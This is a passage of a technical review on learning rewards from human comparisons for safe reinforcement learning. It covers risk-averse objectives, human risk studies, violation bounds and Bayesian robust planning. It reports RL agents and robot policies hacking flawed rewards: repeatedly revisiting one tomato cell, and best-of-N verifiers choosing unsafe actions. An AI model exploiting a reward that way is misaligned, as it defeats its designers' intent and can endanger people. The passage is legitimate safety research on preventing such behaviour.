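Their algorithm estimates both the reward and the environment's transition probabilities, keeps every policy that could still be the best, and compares the two that differ most. They prove that its total regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best policy under the chosen objective, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. For static CVaR, the bound is inversely proportional to the chosen fraction of worst outcomes, so it is eight times as large at 5% as at 40%. The bound for the nested objective is also larger when some states are hard to reach, because a cautious agent needs information about rare states it has seldom visited.

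Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in an environment with four states, three actions and six steps per episode, running each setting 50 times. They also tested it on a simulated running cheetah, using a linear approximation, 10 million time steps and 10,000 comparisons that a program derived from cumulative reward. Regret grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. In bad scenarios, it was significantly lower than for the earlier algorithms. Stronger risk aversion made the results more variable. The experiments show that an agent can learn to pursue a cautious objective from comparisons, but they did not count violations or use human annotators.

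### How people behave when there is a risk

The argument that human comparisons lead to fewer safety violations assumes that people are risk-averse. Experiments on rare, serious losses mostly support this. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people chose to stop. This held whether the researchers stated the probability, gave it as 19 red lights in 380, or left it out.

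The same majority stopped when the chance was 95%, so some of them may have been following a rule about yellow lights. But they paid some attention to the numbers, because when one option was much better on average, people chose it in 93% of trials. CPT predicted the choices at 5% much better than a model based on average reward did, but the two were about equally accurate at 95%.

In a second task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials, even though Kwon and colleagues had encouraged them to maximise their points. The robot that used CPT to predict their choices got in their way less often.

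Choosing the stable tower gave up only one point on average, so participants' preference for it is weaker evidence of risk aversion than it looks. Under the standard version of cumulative prospect theory (CPT), with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, a 20% chance of a gain counts as 26%, and the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. A learner that assumed those values would have predicted the wrong tower. CPT succeeded here because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to the participants' own choices.

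People also differ in how cautious they are. Singh and colleagues had ten people follow an erratic car in a driving simulator as closely as they could without hitting it. One driver stayed about three car lengths behind and appeared to be risk-neutral. Another stayed about six behind. The leading car's braking manoeuvre had a probability of 30%, but the more cautious driver behaved as if it were between 50% and 85%. A risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's distance 22% more accurately than a risk-neutral one, but made little difference for the driver who stayed close. Nobody had told the drivers the probabilities, so the cautious driver may have disliked the risk or misjudged it. A single learned reward for all ten people would fit some of them badly.

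People are sometimes risk-seeking in tasks that involve controlling their own bodies. In *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2015) describe their earlier experiment in which people moved a cursor as close as they dared to the edge of a virtual cliff. They went closer than a risk-neutral planner would have, especially when they controlled the cursor by leaning with their whole body. They may have misjudged how much their own movements varied, and so taken more risk than they realised. In other pointing tasks, with a penalty area next to the target, people came close to the best possible average score, according to *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*.

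A real threat can change this behaviour. O'Brien and Ahmed asked 20 people to choose between targets of different widths and prizes, first at ground level and then at the edge of a platform 0.8 metres high. In the leaning task, people overweighted small probabilities more on the platform, which O'Brien and Ahmed interpret as caution about falling. Overall, though, the platform's effect varied from person to person. Someone watching a simulated robot faces no such threat, so their comparisons may show less caution than they would want from a robot working beside them.

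In all these studies, people chose for themselves, whereas an annotator compares an agent's actions. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons of an agent's actions from 50 people, using a ten-by-ten gridworld where a van makes deliveries. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and smaller rewards and penalties depend on the road. Participants learned these values in dollars and practised driving the van before they compared clips.

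The regret model predicted people's answers better than the sum of rewards did. The average prediction error, measured as the negative log of the probability given to each actual answer, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for a coin flip. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answer, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. People's answers also depended on whether a clip ended in a better or worse position than it started, which fits the idea that people judge danger before any harm occurs.

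In Knox and colleagues' task, the van always moves where the driver sends it, so the comparisons involve no risk of a slip and can't show whether people are risk-averse. The data also provide little information about how much people's aversion to violations varies, because the researchers removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, assuming these participants had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

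## Why a better reward estimate should reduce violations, and when it does not

An agent that has estimated h, the penalty for a slip, still has to choose a route. If it maximises average return, it values the short route at 46 − 0.05h and the long route at 42. The two are equal when

46 − 0.05h = 42, so h = 80

Below this break-even value the agent takes the short route, and above it the long one:

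| Estimate of h | Short route | Long route | Choice | Violations per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 42 | Short | 5 |
| 60 | 43 | 42 | Short | 5 |
| 100 | 41 | 42 | Long | 0 |

Suppose the true h is 100. Improving the estimate from 20 to 60 halves the error but doesn't change the agent's behaviour, while improving it from 60 to 100 removes every violation. An estimate of 1,000 would also remove them all, although it is much further from the truth than 20.

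Now suppose the true h is 60. An agent with a perfect estimate takes the short route and commits five violations per 100 episodes. It is right to do so if average return is the standard, because the short route's true average is 43, one more than the long route's. An agent that wrongly estimates h at 100 commits no violations and loses one point per episode. (A risk-averse person with an h of 60 might still want the long route.)

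### Raising the penalty

The same reasoning applies to any task in which each violation has a fixed penalty. Let T be a policy's average task return and N its average number of violations. The agent maximises T − hN, using its estimate of h. Let policy 1 be the best one for a low estimate h₁, and policy 2 the best one for a higher estimate h₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own estimate:

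T₁ − h₁N₁ ≥ T₂ − h₁N₂

T₂ − h₂N₂ ≥ T₁ − h₂N₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the task returns leaves

(h₂ − h₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0

Since h₂ is larger than h₁, N₂ cannot be larger than N₁, so raising the estimated penalty never increases the number of violations. This is the best case for the argument that better estimates make agents safer, but it depends on several assumptions. The agent must find the best policy and predict the results of its actions correctly. The events that the person dislikes must be the ones that the benchmark counts. The rest of the reward estimate must stay the same. The old estimate of h must also have been too low, because if it was too high, correcting it can only leave the count unchanged or raise it.

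In practice the number of violations usually falls more gradually than in the route example, because an agent faces many choices with different break-even values. The break-even value is the number of extra steps in the detour divided by the chance of a slip. If detours of 2, 4 and 10 steps avoid hazards that each carry a 5% chance of a slip, the values are 40, 80 and 200, so raising the estimate from 20 to 60 makes the agent avoid only the first hazard.

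Randomness in the policy also makes the change more gradual. Suppose the agent takes the short route with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two estimated returns. It then commits about 4.8 violations per 100 episodes with an estimate of 20, 3.7 with 60 and 1.3 with 100, so even the improvement from 20 to 60 reduces violations.

### Annotators who agree about safety

If people mind violations enough, the exact size of the penalty might not matter. Lin and Brown use this idea to learn from a crowd of annotators who want different things but agree about safety. Each annotator's reward has a part of their own, r_user, and a shared part, which is −K for every unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If

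K > 2L × (the largest size of r_user on any step)

where L is the number of steps in a clip, then every annotator prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. The reason is that an annotator's own rewards over L steps can differ between two clips by at most the right-hand side, and a single violation costs more than that. With unlimited comparisons, a single reward fitted to the whole crowd's answers then also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one.

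The condition is strict. In the route example, an episode lasts up to eight steps and the step that reaches the goal has a reward of 49, so h would have to exceed 784, nearly ten times the break-even value.

The theorem also guarantees only the order of the clips, which isn't enough when chance affects the outcome. In the route example, a learned penalty of 5 ranks the three kinds of clip correctly, at 46, 42 and 41, with the slip last. But an agent that maximises this reward expects 45.75 from the short route and takes it every time. This probably matters less for Lin and Brown's simulated robots, because the physics adds little randomness.

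They also derive a limit on the number of violations. If a policy's average utility falls short of the best possible by δ, they conclude that

expected violations ≤ δ/K

When the agent combines several learned skills in one episode, the shortfalls add up. If K is 10 and the total shortfall is 5, the limit is half a violation per episode. The proof assumes the worst case is that violations account for the whole shortfall. This leaves out the task reward that an agent can gain by committing a violation.

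In the route example with an h of 100, the short route has an average return of 41 and the long one 42, so the shortfall is 1 and the formula gives a limit of 0.01 violations per episode. The actual rate is 0.05. Slips lower the short route's average return by 5 points, but taking four fewer steps raises it by 4. If the best policy has no violations, adding this gain in task reward to the shortfall corrects the formula, giving (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. With an h of 60, the best policy takes the short route, so the shortfall is 0 and the original formula wrongly gives a limit of zero.

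### Six simulated tasks

Lin and Brown tested two ways of using the crowd's comparisons. In reward combination, the agent receives a reward for a new task that contains no safety information, and adds the reward learned from the crowd:

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × learned reward

Their own approach learns skills instead. An encoder reads a set of 16 comparisons by one annotator and produces a short code summarising what that annotator seems to want. For each code, the program trains a skill, which is a policy that acts on those preferences. On a new task, a second policy chooses a code at every step to maximise only the task reward. Since every skill comes from annotators who dislike violations, any mixture of skills should be fairly safe. The Safe-VPL version learns a reward for each code and then a policy, while the Safe-CPL version trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

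In three of the tasks a ball has to reach a target, run at a given speed or circle a point without entering forbidden areas. In the other three an ant, a swimmer and a two-legged cheetah move in a given direction under a speed limit. The table has the average cost returns when all training used stored data, with ω at 0.5:

| Task | Task reward alone | Reward combination | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
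| Reach | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Run | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Circle | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant | 488.1 | 38.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Swimmer | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheetah | 696.3 | 74.2 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Average normalised cost | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average normalised reward | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The normalised cost is each task's cost divided by the cost of the agent trained on task reward alone. The normalised reward is 0 for a random policy and 1 for an agent with access to the true safety reward.

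All three methods removed nearly all the violations. But reward combination's average of 0.05 is less good than it looks, because its ant and cheetah both exceeded the usual threshold of 25. Its results for the ant also varied greatly between the three training runs.

The differences between tasks fit the break-even calculation. In Run, the agent gives up almost no task reward by staying between the walls, so even a small learned penalty is enough to keep it there. The cheetah gains a lot by breaking its speed limit. The agent trained on task reward alone earned 2,478 more points than the one with access to the true safety reward and committed about 696 more violations, a gain of roughly 3.6 points per violation. A penalty much smaller than this would not deter it.

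Changing the weight ω alters the effective penalty in the same way as changing the estimate of h. Relative to the task reward, ω multiplies the learned penalty by ω/(1 − ω), which is one ninth when ω is 0.1 and nine when ω is 0.9. The results depended heavily on ω, so the same learned reward can lead to very different violation counts. Averaged over ten weights from 0.1 to 1, reward combination had a normalised cost of 0.35, and for the cheetah the cost was 1.17, worse than with no learned reward.

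These results don't confirm the theorem, because the experiments didn't meet its condition. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because a larger penalty harmed exploration. In Run, where a clip has 64 steps and an annotator's own reward can reach 1 per step, the condition requires K to be above 128. With K at 10, an annotator who wants a speed of 5 would rate a clip at that speed with one violation at about 54 and a safe clip of the robot standing still at about 5, so they would usually prefer the unsafe clip. The comparisons still contained enough information about safety for the methods to work.

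### Noisy and unbalanced annotators

Lin and Brown provide the most direct evidence that better information about people's wishes reduces violations. When they reversed a random share of the answers to the comparisons, violations rose with that share while task reward stayed much the same. Using fewer comparisons had a similar effect. The method and tasks stayed fixed in both experiments, so the quality of the information probably explains the change.

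Policies were also less safe when each set contained fewer comparisons from the same annotator, even when the total number of comparisons was the same. If a small set happens to compare only unsafe clips, the annotator picks the less unsafe clip each time, and its behavior can look like what the annotator wants. A larger set is more likely to include a safe clip that the annotator prefers to it.

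An unbalanced mix of annotators mainly threatens task performance. Lin and Brown prove that once one type of annotator supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks every clip as that type would. If all types agree about safety, the reward still ranks safe clips above unsafe ones, but it can push the agent towards the majority's target or speed when the new task requires a different one.

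They tested this by letting one type supply ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over the ten weights, the normalised reward for reward combination fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its normalised cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Most of the rise in cost came from Run, where the variation between training runs was as large as the average itself, so the effect on safety is uncertain. Safe-VPL's cost went from 0.02 to 0.03 and Safe-CPL's from 0.02 to 0.04. (In all these experiments, programs supplied the comparisons.)

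### Questions about imagined danger

Lin and Brown's stored data included many unsafe clips because they had deliberately trained some agents without a safety reward. People need to see such clips to object to the danger, but collecting them normally means letting an agent do dangerous things. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that a self-driving car would have to drive off a cliff to learn not to.

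An earlier method, ReQueST, asks about imagined behaviour instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It works in three stages:

1. A program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, such as random movements.
2. It uses the model to invent clips, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The program fits several reward networks to the labels and repeats the process.
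3. The agent plans its actions with the learned model and the learned reward.

The program generates four kinds of clip: clips on which the reward networks disagree, clips with a high predicted reward, clips with a low predicted reward, and clips unlike any earlier one. Those with a high predicted reward are useful because the person may see that the behaviour is bad, which corrects the estimate before the agent acts on it.

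In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square without entering a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, far from the trap. In the test it started in the upper right, so it had to go around the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two comparison methods, which used feedback only on real behaviour in the training environment, recognised no unsafe states and had a failure rate of 75%.

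Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that agents would rarely meet the trap during training, and used simulated users who labelled every step correctly. The experiment shows how much a missing piece of the reward can matter, but the 75% figure would not apply to an ordinary task. The claim that ReQueST learns safely is also limited, because the random behaviour in the first stage can be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or spreading the harm over many later tasks that use the same model.

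Rahtz and colleagues later applied ReQueST to a 3D environment, with all feedback from real people. Their paper, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), reports about a tenth as many unsafe events as reinforcement learning typically involves during training. It adds that the number could approach zero if the people who supply the recorded behaviour avoid danger. But the method requires people who can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states.

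### Small average errors and large regret

A reward estimate can be accurate on nearly all the data and still lead to a bad policy, because the agent seeks the behaviour with the highest estimated reward, even if that behaviour hardly appears in the data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this error-regret mismatch. They measure the error of an estimate as its average distance from the true reward over the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

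A third route in the example, with h at 100, shows how this can happen. The new route takes six steps and crosses a cell where the agent always slips, so its true return is 50 − 6 − 100 = −56. Suppose steps into this cell make up 0.1% of the training data, and the reward estimate is perfect except that it gives the slip a bonus of 10 instead of a penalty of 100. The error on that step is 110, so the average error over the training data is 0.11, or about 0.07% of the reward's range of −101 to 49. But the agent now values the third route at 54, so it takes that route and slips in every episode.

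By contrast, an estimate that doubled every reward would have an average error more than 50 times as large, yet it would lead to the best route. The average error is therefore a poor guide to the number of violations.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every action in every state. The largest error allowed is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. Suppose a gridworld has 1,000 state-action pairs, all equally common in the data. Under their formula, the average error can be at most about 0.007% of the range to keep regret below 0.1. Most real tasks have far more states and much less even coverage.

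If the permitted error is fixed in advance, the guarantee fails whenever some bad policy visits only states and actions that are rare enough in the data. With an error limit of 1%, for instance, 100 bad policies that share no states or actions are enough to make every dataset unsafe in this sense, because no dataset can cover all of them well enough. A robot that can break many different objects in many places may have this problem. Training methods that keep the agent close to a trusted policy have a similar problem if a bad enough policy is rare enough in the data.

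These worst-case results show that some misleading estimate fits the data, but they do not establish how likely training is to find it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case. High regret does not always involve violations, since a robot that does nothing can also have high regret. The results mean that accuracy on ordinary clips is not enough evidence that an agent will behave safely when it maximises the estimate.

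### Watering the same tomato

More comparisons can even make a policy temporarily worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) found this in a rearranged version of the 2017 tomato gridworld. The agent has 100 steps to water tomatoes by visiting their cells, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The visible reward also increases when the agent visits a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered.

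One method tested was an improved version of the approach of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a reward from comparisons alone. Each round added 361 comparisons of whole episodes, and a program answered them using the true reward. After about 1,800 comparisons, the agent received learned reward for every entry into a tomato cell, including repeat visits, so it stayed at a single tomato. Its performance recovered with further comparisons but continued to fluctuate.

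The mistake fits the data well because, in most of the episodes that the program compared, an agent that entered more tomato cells had also watered more tomatoes, so both rewards ranked the episodes in the same order. But if an agent entered the same cell 50 times, the learned reward would count 50 tomatoes and the true reward would count one. Once the agent has learned this behaviour, new comparisons can include it and correct the estimate, which may be why performance recovered.

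Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured true return in this task, not violations, and staying at one tomato is a task failure rather than a danger. But the same kind of error could affect safety. For example, a robot rewarded for each approach to a safe exit might learn to leave and re-enter a dangerous room.

Their own method starts with the designer's flawed reward and learns a correction to it. It compares episodes from the current agent with episodes from a reference policy, which in this task waters only some of the tomatoes. Where the designer's reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the worse episode's reward and leaves the better one's unchanged. This avoids adding new rewards for whatever the reference policy happens to do.

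The method needed far fewer comparisons in the tomato task and was much more stable. An alternative method also corrected the designer's reward but compared only the agent's own episodes. Its agent kept returning to the tomatoes near the sprinkler and never learned about the rest. But even with the new method, training the agent for longer on the same corrected reward eventually made the patient's results worse in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes.

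### Imperfect predictions and more candidates

An agent with the right reward can still commit violations if it predicts the results of its actions badly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, using a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposes N short sequences of movements, and a separate program, the verifier, simulates each one for five steps and scores it. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process.

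Half of the score is for task progress and half is for safety. Under their formula, one predicted violation lowers the total by 0.1, so the verifier will accept a violation that adds more than 0.2 to task progress. An agent that uses this score can therefore knowingly choose a violation, as the agent in the route example does when h is below 80.

The experiments covered 60 simulated cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark: 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, in which the robot has to handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and simulated hands. Khattar and colleagues ran each case ten times per setting, with at most 200 steps per episode. They introduced three errors into the verifier while leaving the robot and its environment unchanged. One added random errors, typically about 10 centimetres in each direction, to the predicted positions of objects. The others made the simulated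 arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. These are the results with 75 candidates:

| Verifier | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Perfect | 4.5% | 49.8% |
| Errors in object positions | 9.8% | 44.5% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 7.8% | 48.7% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 9.5% | 47.8% |

A perfect verifier more than halved the share of episodes with a violation, while the faulty verifiers lost between nearly 60% and about 90% of this benefit. On average, the robot was no less safe with a faulty verifier than with none. With 600 episodes per row, chance alone could shift each rate by about two percentage points, so the verifier with errors in object positions may not have helped at all.

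In some groups of tasks, considering more candidates made the robot more dangerous. When the arm in the verifier responded too strongly, violations in the hardest tasks near simulated hands rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. In a banana-placing task, with an arm that responded too weakly, they rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each banana figure comes from only ten episodes, so the examples are illustrations rather than typical effects.

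More candidates also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe but look safe and score very well. The chance of having at least one of these is about 5% with five candidates and 53% with 75. When one is present, choosing the highest-scoring candidate tends to select it.

Khattar and colleagues found this pattern even with a stricter rule that discarded every candidate with a predicted violation before choosing the best of the rest. In tests on recorded decisions with errors in object positions, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger safety penalty could not have prevented these choices, because the verifier predicted no violation to penalise.

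The researchers wrote the verifier's scoring rule themselves, so these experiments test prediction errors, not errors in a reward learned from people. Khattar and colleagues cite a study by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with a reward learned from human preferences reduced the true task return by up to 76%, and choosing the best of several candidates could be worse than taking a single one.

Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, reduced violations. At the best settings, they fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm responded too weakly and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. But the best setting differed between the two errors, and a designer would not usually know which one the verifier has.

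Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the weights on safety and task progress to maximise the true score of the chosen candidate. For the verifier with errors in object positions, the best weight on safety was zero. The verifier's safety predictions were apparently so unreliable that ignoring them improved the average score. With the new weights, the robot safely completed 47.7% of tasks instead of 45.5%, but its violating-episode rate rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

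## Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

So far, the agent in the route example has acted on a single estimate of h, even when other values also fit its evidence. It could instead keep every reward function that fits the evidence, assign each a probability, and avoid behaviour that gets a very low reward under some of them.

This kind of caution comes from the agent's lack of information about the reward, not from the person's own risk aversion, so it can make sense even if the person is risk-neutral. (The cautious objective in RA-PbRL was different again, since it concerned chance in the environment.)

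### Three candidate penalties

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called BROIL, which has three steps:

1. The agent gives each candidate reward a probability, based on its evidence.
2. It works out the expected return of each policy under each candidate.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest value of

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

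Here the expected return is an average over all the candidates, and the CVaR is an average over the worst few, such as the worst 10% by probability. The agent ignores its uncertainty and acts on the average reward when λ is 1, and considers only the worst candidates when λ is 0.

Suppose the agent in the route example has three candidates for h:

| Candidate h | Probability | Short route | Long route |
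|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 45 | 42 |
| 60 | 30% | 43 | 42 |
| 200 | 10% | 36 | 42 |

The short route has an expected return of 43.5 and a CVaR at 10% of 36. The long route scores 42 on both. The agent takes the short route only if 43.5λ + 36(1 − λ) is more than 42, which requires a λ above 0.8. With λ at 0.5, it takes the long route and commits no violations. If h is really 200, this is the right choice. If h is 60, the detour is needless and lowers the average return by one point per episode.

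More evidence about h can lead the agent to stop taking the detour. Suppose the person compares a clip with one slip to a clip with 100 wasted steps, and answers correctly 90% of the time. They should prefer the slip if their h is 20 or 60, and the wasted steps if it is 200. If they pick the slip, the probability that h is 200 falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the short route's CVaR rises to 42.1. The agent then takes the short route for any λ.

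That answer improved the agent's knowledge of the reward and raised its violations from 0 to 5 per 100 episodes. A cautious agent can therefore commit more violations when its estimate improves, because some of its earlier safety came from uncertainty about the reward. If the person had picked the wasted steps, the probability of 200 would have risen to 50%, and even an agent with λ = 1 would have taken the long route.

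The 5% chance of a slip may be an estimate too. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, point out that a CVaR calculated from one estimated distribution gives no protection if the estimate is wrong. They keep every distribution p that satisfies

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α)/n

where p̂ is the best estimate, KL measures how far p is from it, n is the amount of relevant evidence, and α sets how well p must explain that evidence. The agent then plans for the worst distribution in the set.

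In the route example, with α at 0.05 and 20 crossings without a slip, the set includes slip chances of up to 13.9%, the same bound as for 20 clean test episodes. If h is 60, the worst expected loss is 8.3 points, more than the 4 extra steps, so the agent takes the long route. After 50 clean crossings, the bound is 5.8% and the worst expected loss is 3.5 points, so the agent takes the short route.

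### Inverse reward design and unseen lava

An early version of this idea treated a hand-written reward as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assumed that a designer writes a reward that works well in the training environment but may not have thought about anything outside it. The probability of the written reward, given a true reward, is proportional to

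exp(β × average true return in training)

where the return is that of an agent following the written reward, and β sets how good the designer is at the job. If the training maps contain no lava, a true reward with a huge penalty for lava and one with a huge bonus for it fit the written reward equally well. The candidates therefore agree about grass but disagree about lava, and a cautious planner avoids the lava.

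Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured the violating-episode rate as the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions of the task.

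In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 noisy numbers for each cell. The method still worked well when the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could only label cells as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target.

The planner sampled reward functions from the distribution and, at every step, assumed the lowest reward that any sample gave that cell. This is more pessimistic than using the one sample that scores the whole route worst, but it was much more reliable. To avoid dangerous terrain, the planner needs only one sample that gives each type a low reward, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that gives every dangerous type a low reward.

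Worst-case planning also requires the candidates to share a zero point. Suppose that, in the three-penalty example, the candidate with h at 20 gives every episode 100 points less. It still ranks the routes as before, so comparisons of whole episodes can't detect the change. But it now gives the short route −55 and the long one −58, which are the lowest scores either route gets from any candidate. A pure worst-case planner would switch from the long route to the short one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured every candidate relative to a shared reference, and the average behaviour in training worked best as that reference.

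Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tried a similar idea on a simulated ground robot. A person drove it along asphalt in a part of a village that had no mud, and the robot then had to cross areas that did. They measured the share of each journey spent in mud, which is a cost rate, and averaged it over five runs:

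| Test route | Older method: time in mud | Path length | New method: time in mud | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 327 | 21% | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 267 | 0% | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 465 | 0% | 455 |

On the second route, avoiding the mud made the journey 63% longer. On the third it cost nothing.

These results provide less evidence about caution than they appear to. The new method gives a terrain the lowest possible reward if its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.99. The uncertainty for mud was 0.98, so the rule never applied, and the robot used the average of the candidate rewards for mud. That average was negative largely because Ellis and colleagues allowed rewards from −2 to 1. The older method had left mud at zero, which made it more attractive than grass. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have given both grass and mud the lowest reward, so the robot could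 not have distinguished a terrain the driver disliked from one the driver never saw.

A cautious agent can also ask questions about the reward. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, an agent on a 12×12 grid shows several possible reward functions and asks which one produces the best behaviour on each map in a batch. With ten maps per batch, one question was enough to identify the true reward. An earlier method that used a single map came close to identifying it after about 50 questions but never did.

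While the agent was still unsure, the cautious planner took very safe routes and earned much less reward than an ordinary planner. This loss shrank abruptly at about the time the ordinary planner became optimal, much as the detour disappears in the three-penalty example. The experiments, in which a program answered the questions, measured lost reward and the variance of returns across candidates but did not count violations.

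The best of the four planners tested there subtracted the variance of each cell's reward from the average reward for that cell. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a similar rule on a small grid with one tile of unknown reward. Under the average reward, going through the tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the reward lowers the value of going through to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

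### Balancing average and worst cases

BROIL's λ lets the designer choose between acting on the average reward and planning only for the bad cases. In one example, a factory machine ages through four states, and the agent can replace its parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is probably low but could be very high, especially for an old machine. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 candidate rewards and calculated the CVaR over the worst 1%. The agent never replaced any parts with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it.

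Brown and colleagues' second example is a grid of white and red cells, with a single demonstration that stays on white. An agent acting on the average reward takes a shortcut through the red cells. One of the most cautious versions, with λ at 0, also crossed a red cell, because some candidate reward functions put a large penalty on white cells too, and the longer path has more of them. Another version measured each return relative to the demonstrator's, and with λ near 0 it avoided red cells. An agent can therefore be as cautious as possible about its return and still enter cells that a benchmark's designer would mark as unsafe. Brown and colleagues reported returns across the candidates but did not count visits to red cells.

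Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous control and counted safety violations. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves the policy in small steps and gives extra weight to the candidate reward functions under which the policy currently does worst. With λ at 0.5 and a CVaR over the worst 5%, each of those candidates has 10.5 times the influence it would have if the agent used the average reward.

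In one task, a simulated robot can cross a grey region whose value is uncertain. The five candidate values average +5, but one of them is −500, with a probability of 5%. The robot went straight across when λ was high and almost entirely avoided the region when λ was low. Setting λ to 0 made training unstable, and the resulting policy had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2.

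Two further tasks used human judgements, though very few of them. In the first, a robot collects rubbish and should stay out of a grey border, and it learns from three comparisons of journeys that a person had steered. In the second, a robot arm reaches for a target after five comparisons, none of which show the arm in a region of uncertain value. These are the averages per episode:

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at target | Steps in uncertain region |
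|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average of the candidates | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two methods used the same kind of reward distribution, so comparing them shows fairly directly what caution adds. In the arm task, some candidate reward functions gave the uncertain region a positive reward and others gave it a negative one. The average happened to be positive, so the agent that used it often entered the region.

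Caution also improved performance on the rubbish task. Under the average reward, being on the white floor was worth about as much as collecting rubbish, so the robot could do well by staying there. Under many of the candidate rewards, the white floor had a negative value, so a cautious robot had to collect rubbish to do well under every candidate. But Javed and colleagues reported the result for the best λ on this task, and the arm results come from three training runs that varied very widely.

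### UA-PbRL

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed violation counts for a cautious agent that learns from comparisons, in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and assigns more uncertainty to clips that annotators have rarely compared.

The method estimates φ, the chance that a clip would beat an average one, by counting each of the clip's wins and losses as a vote. A clip with three wins and one loss has an estimated φ of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With 30 wins and 10 losses, the estimate is 74% and the standard deviation is 7 points. The clip's reward is the log odds, ln(φ/(1 − φ)). In continuous tasks, where the same clip rarely appears twice, a neural network estimates the votes from similar clips.

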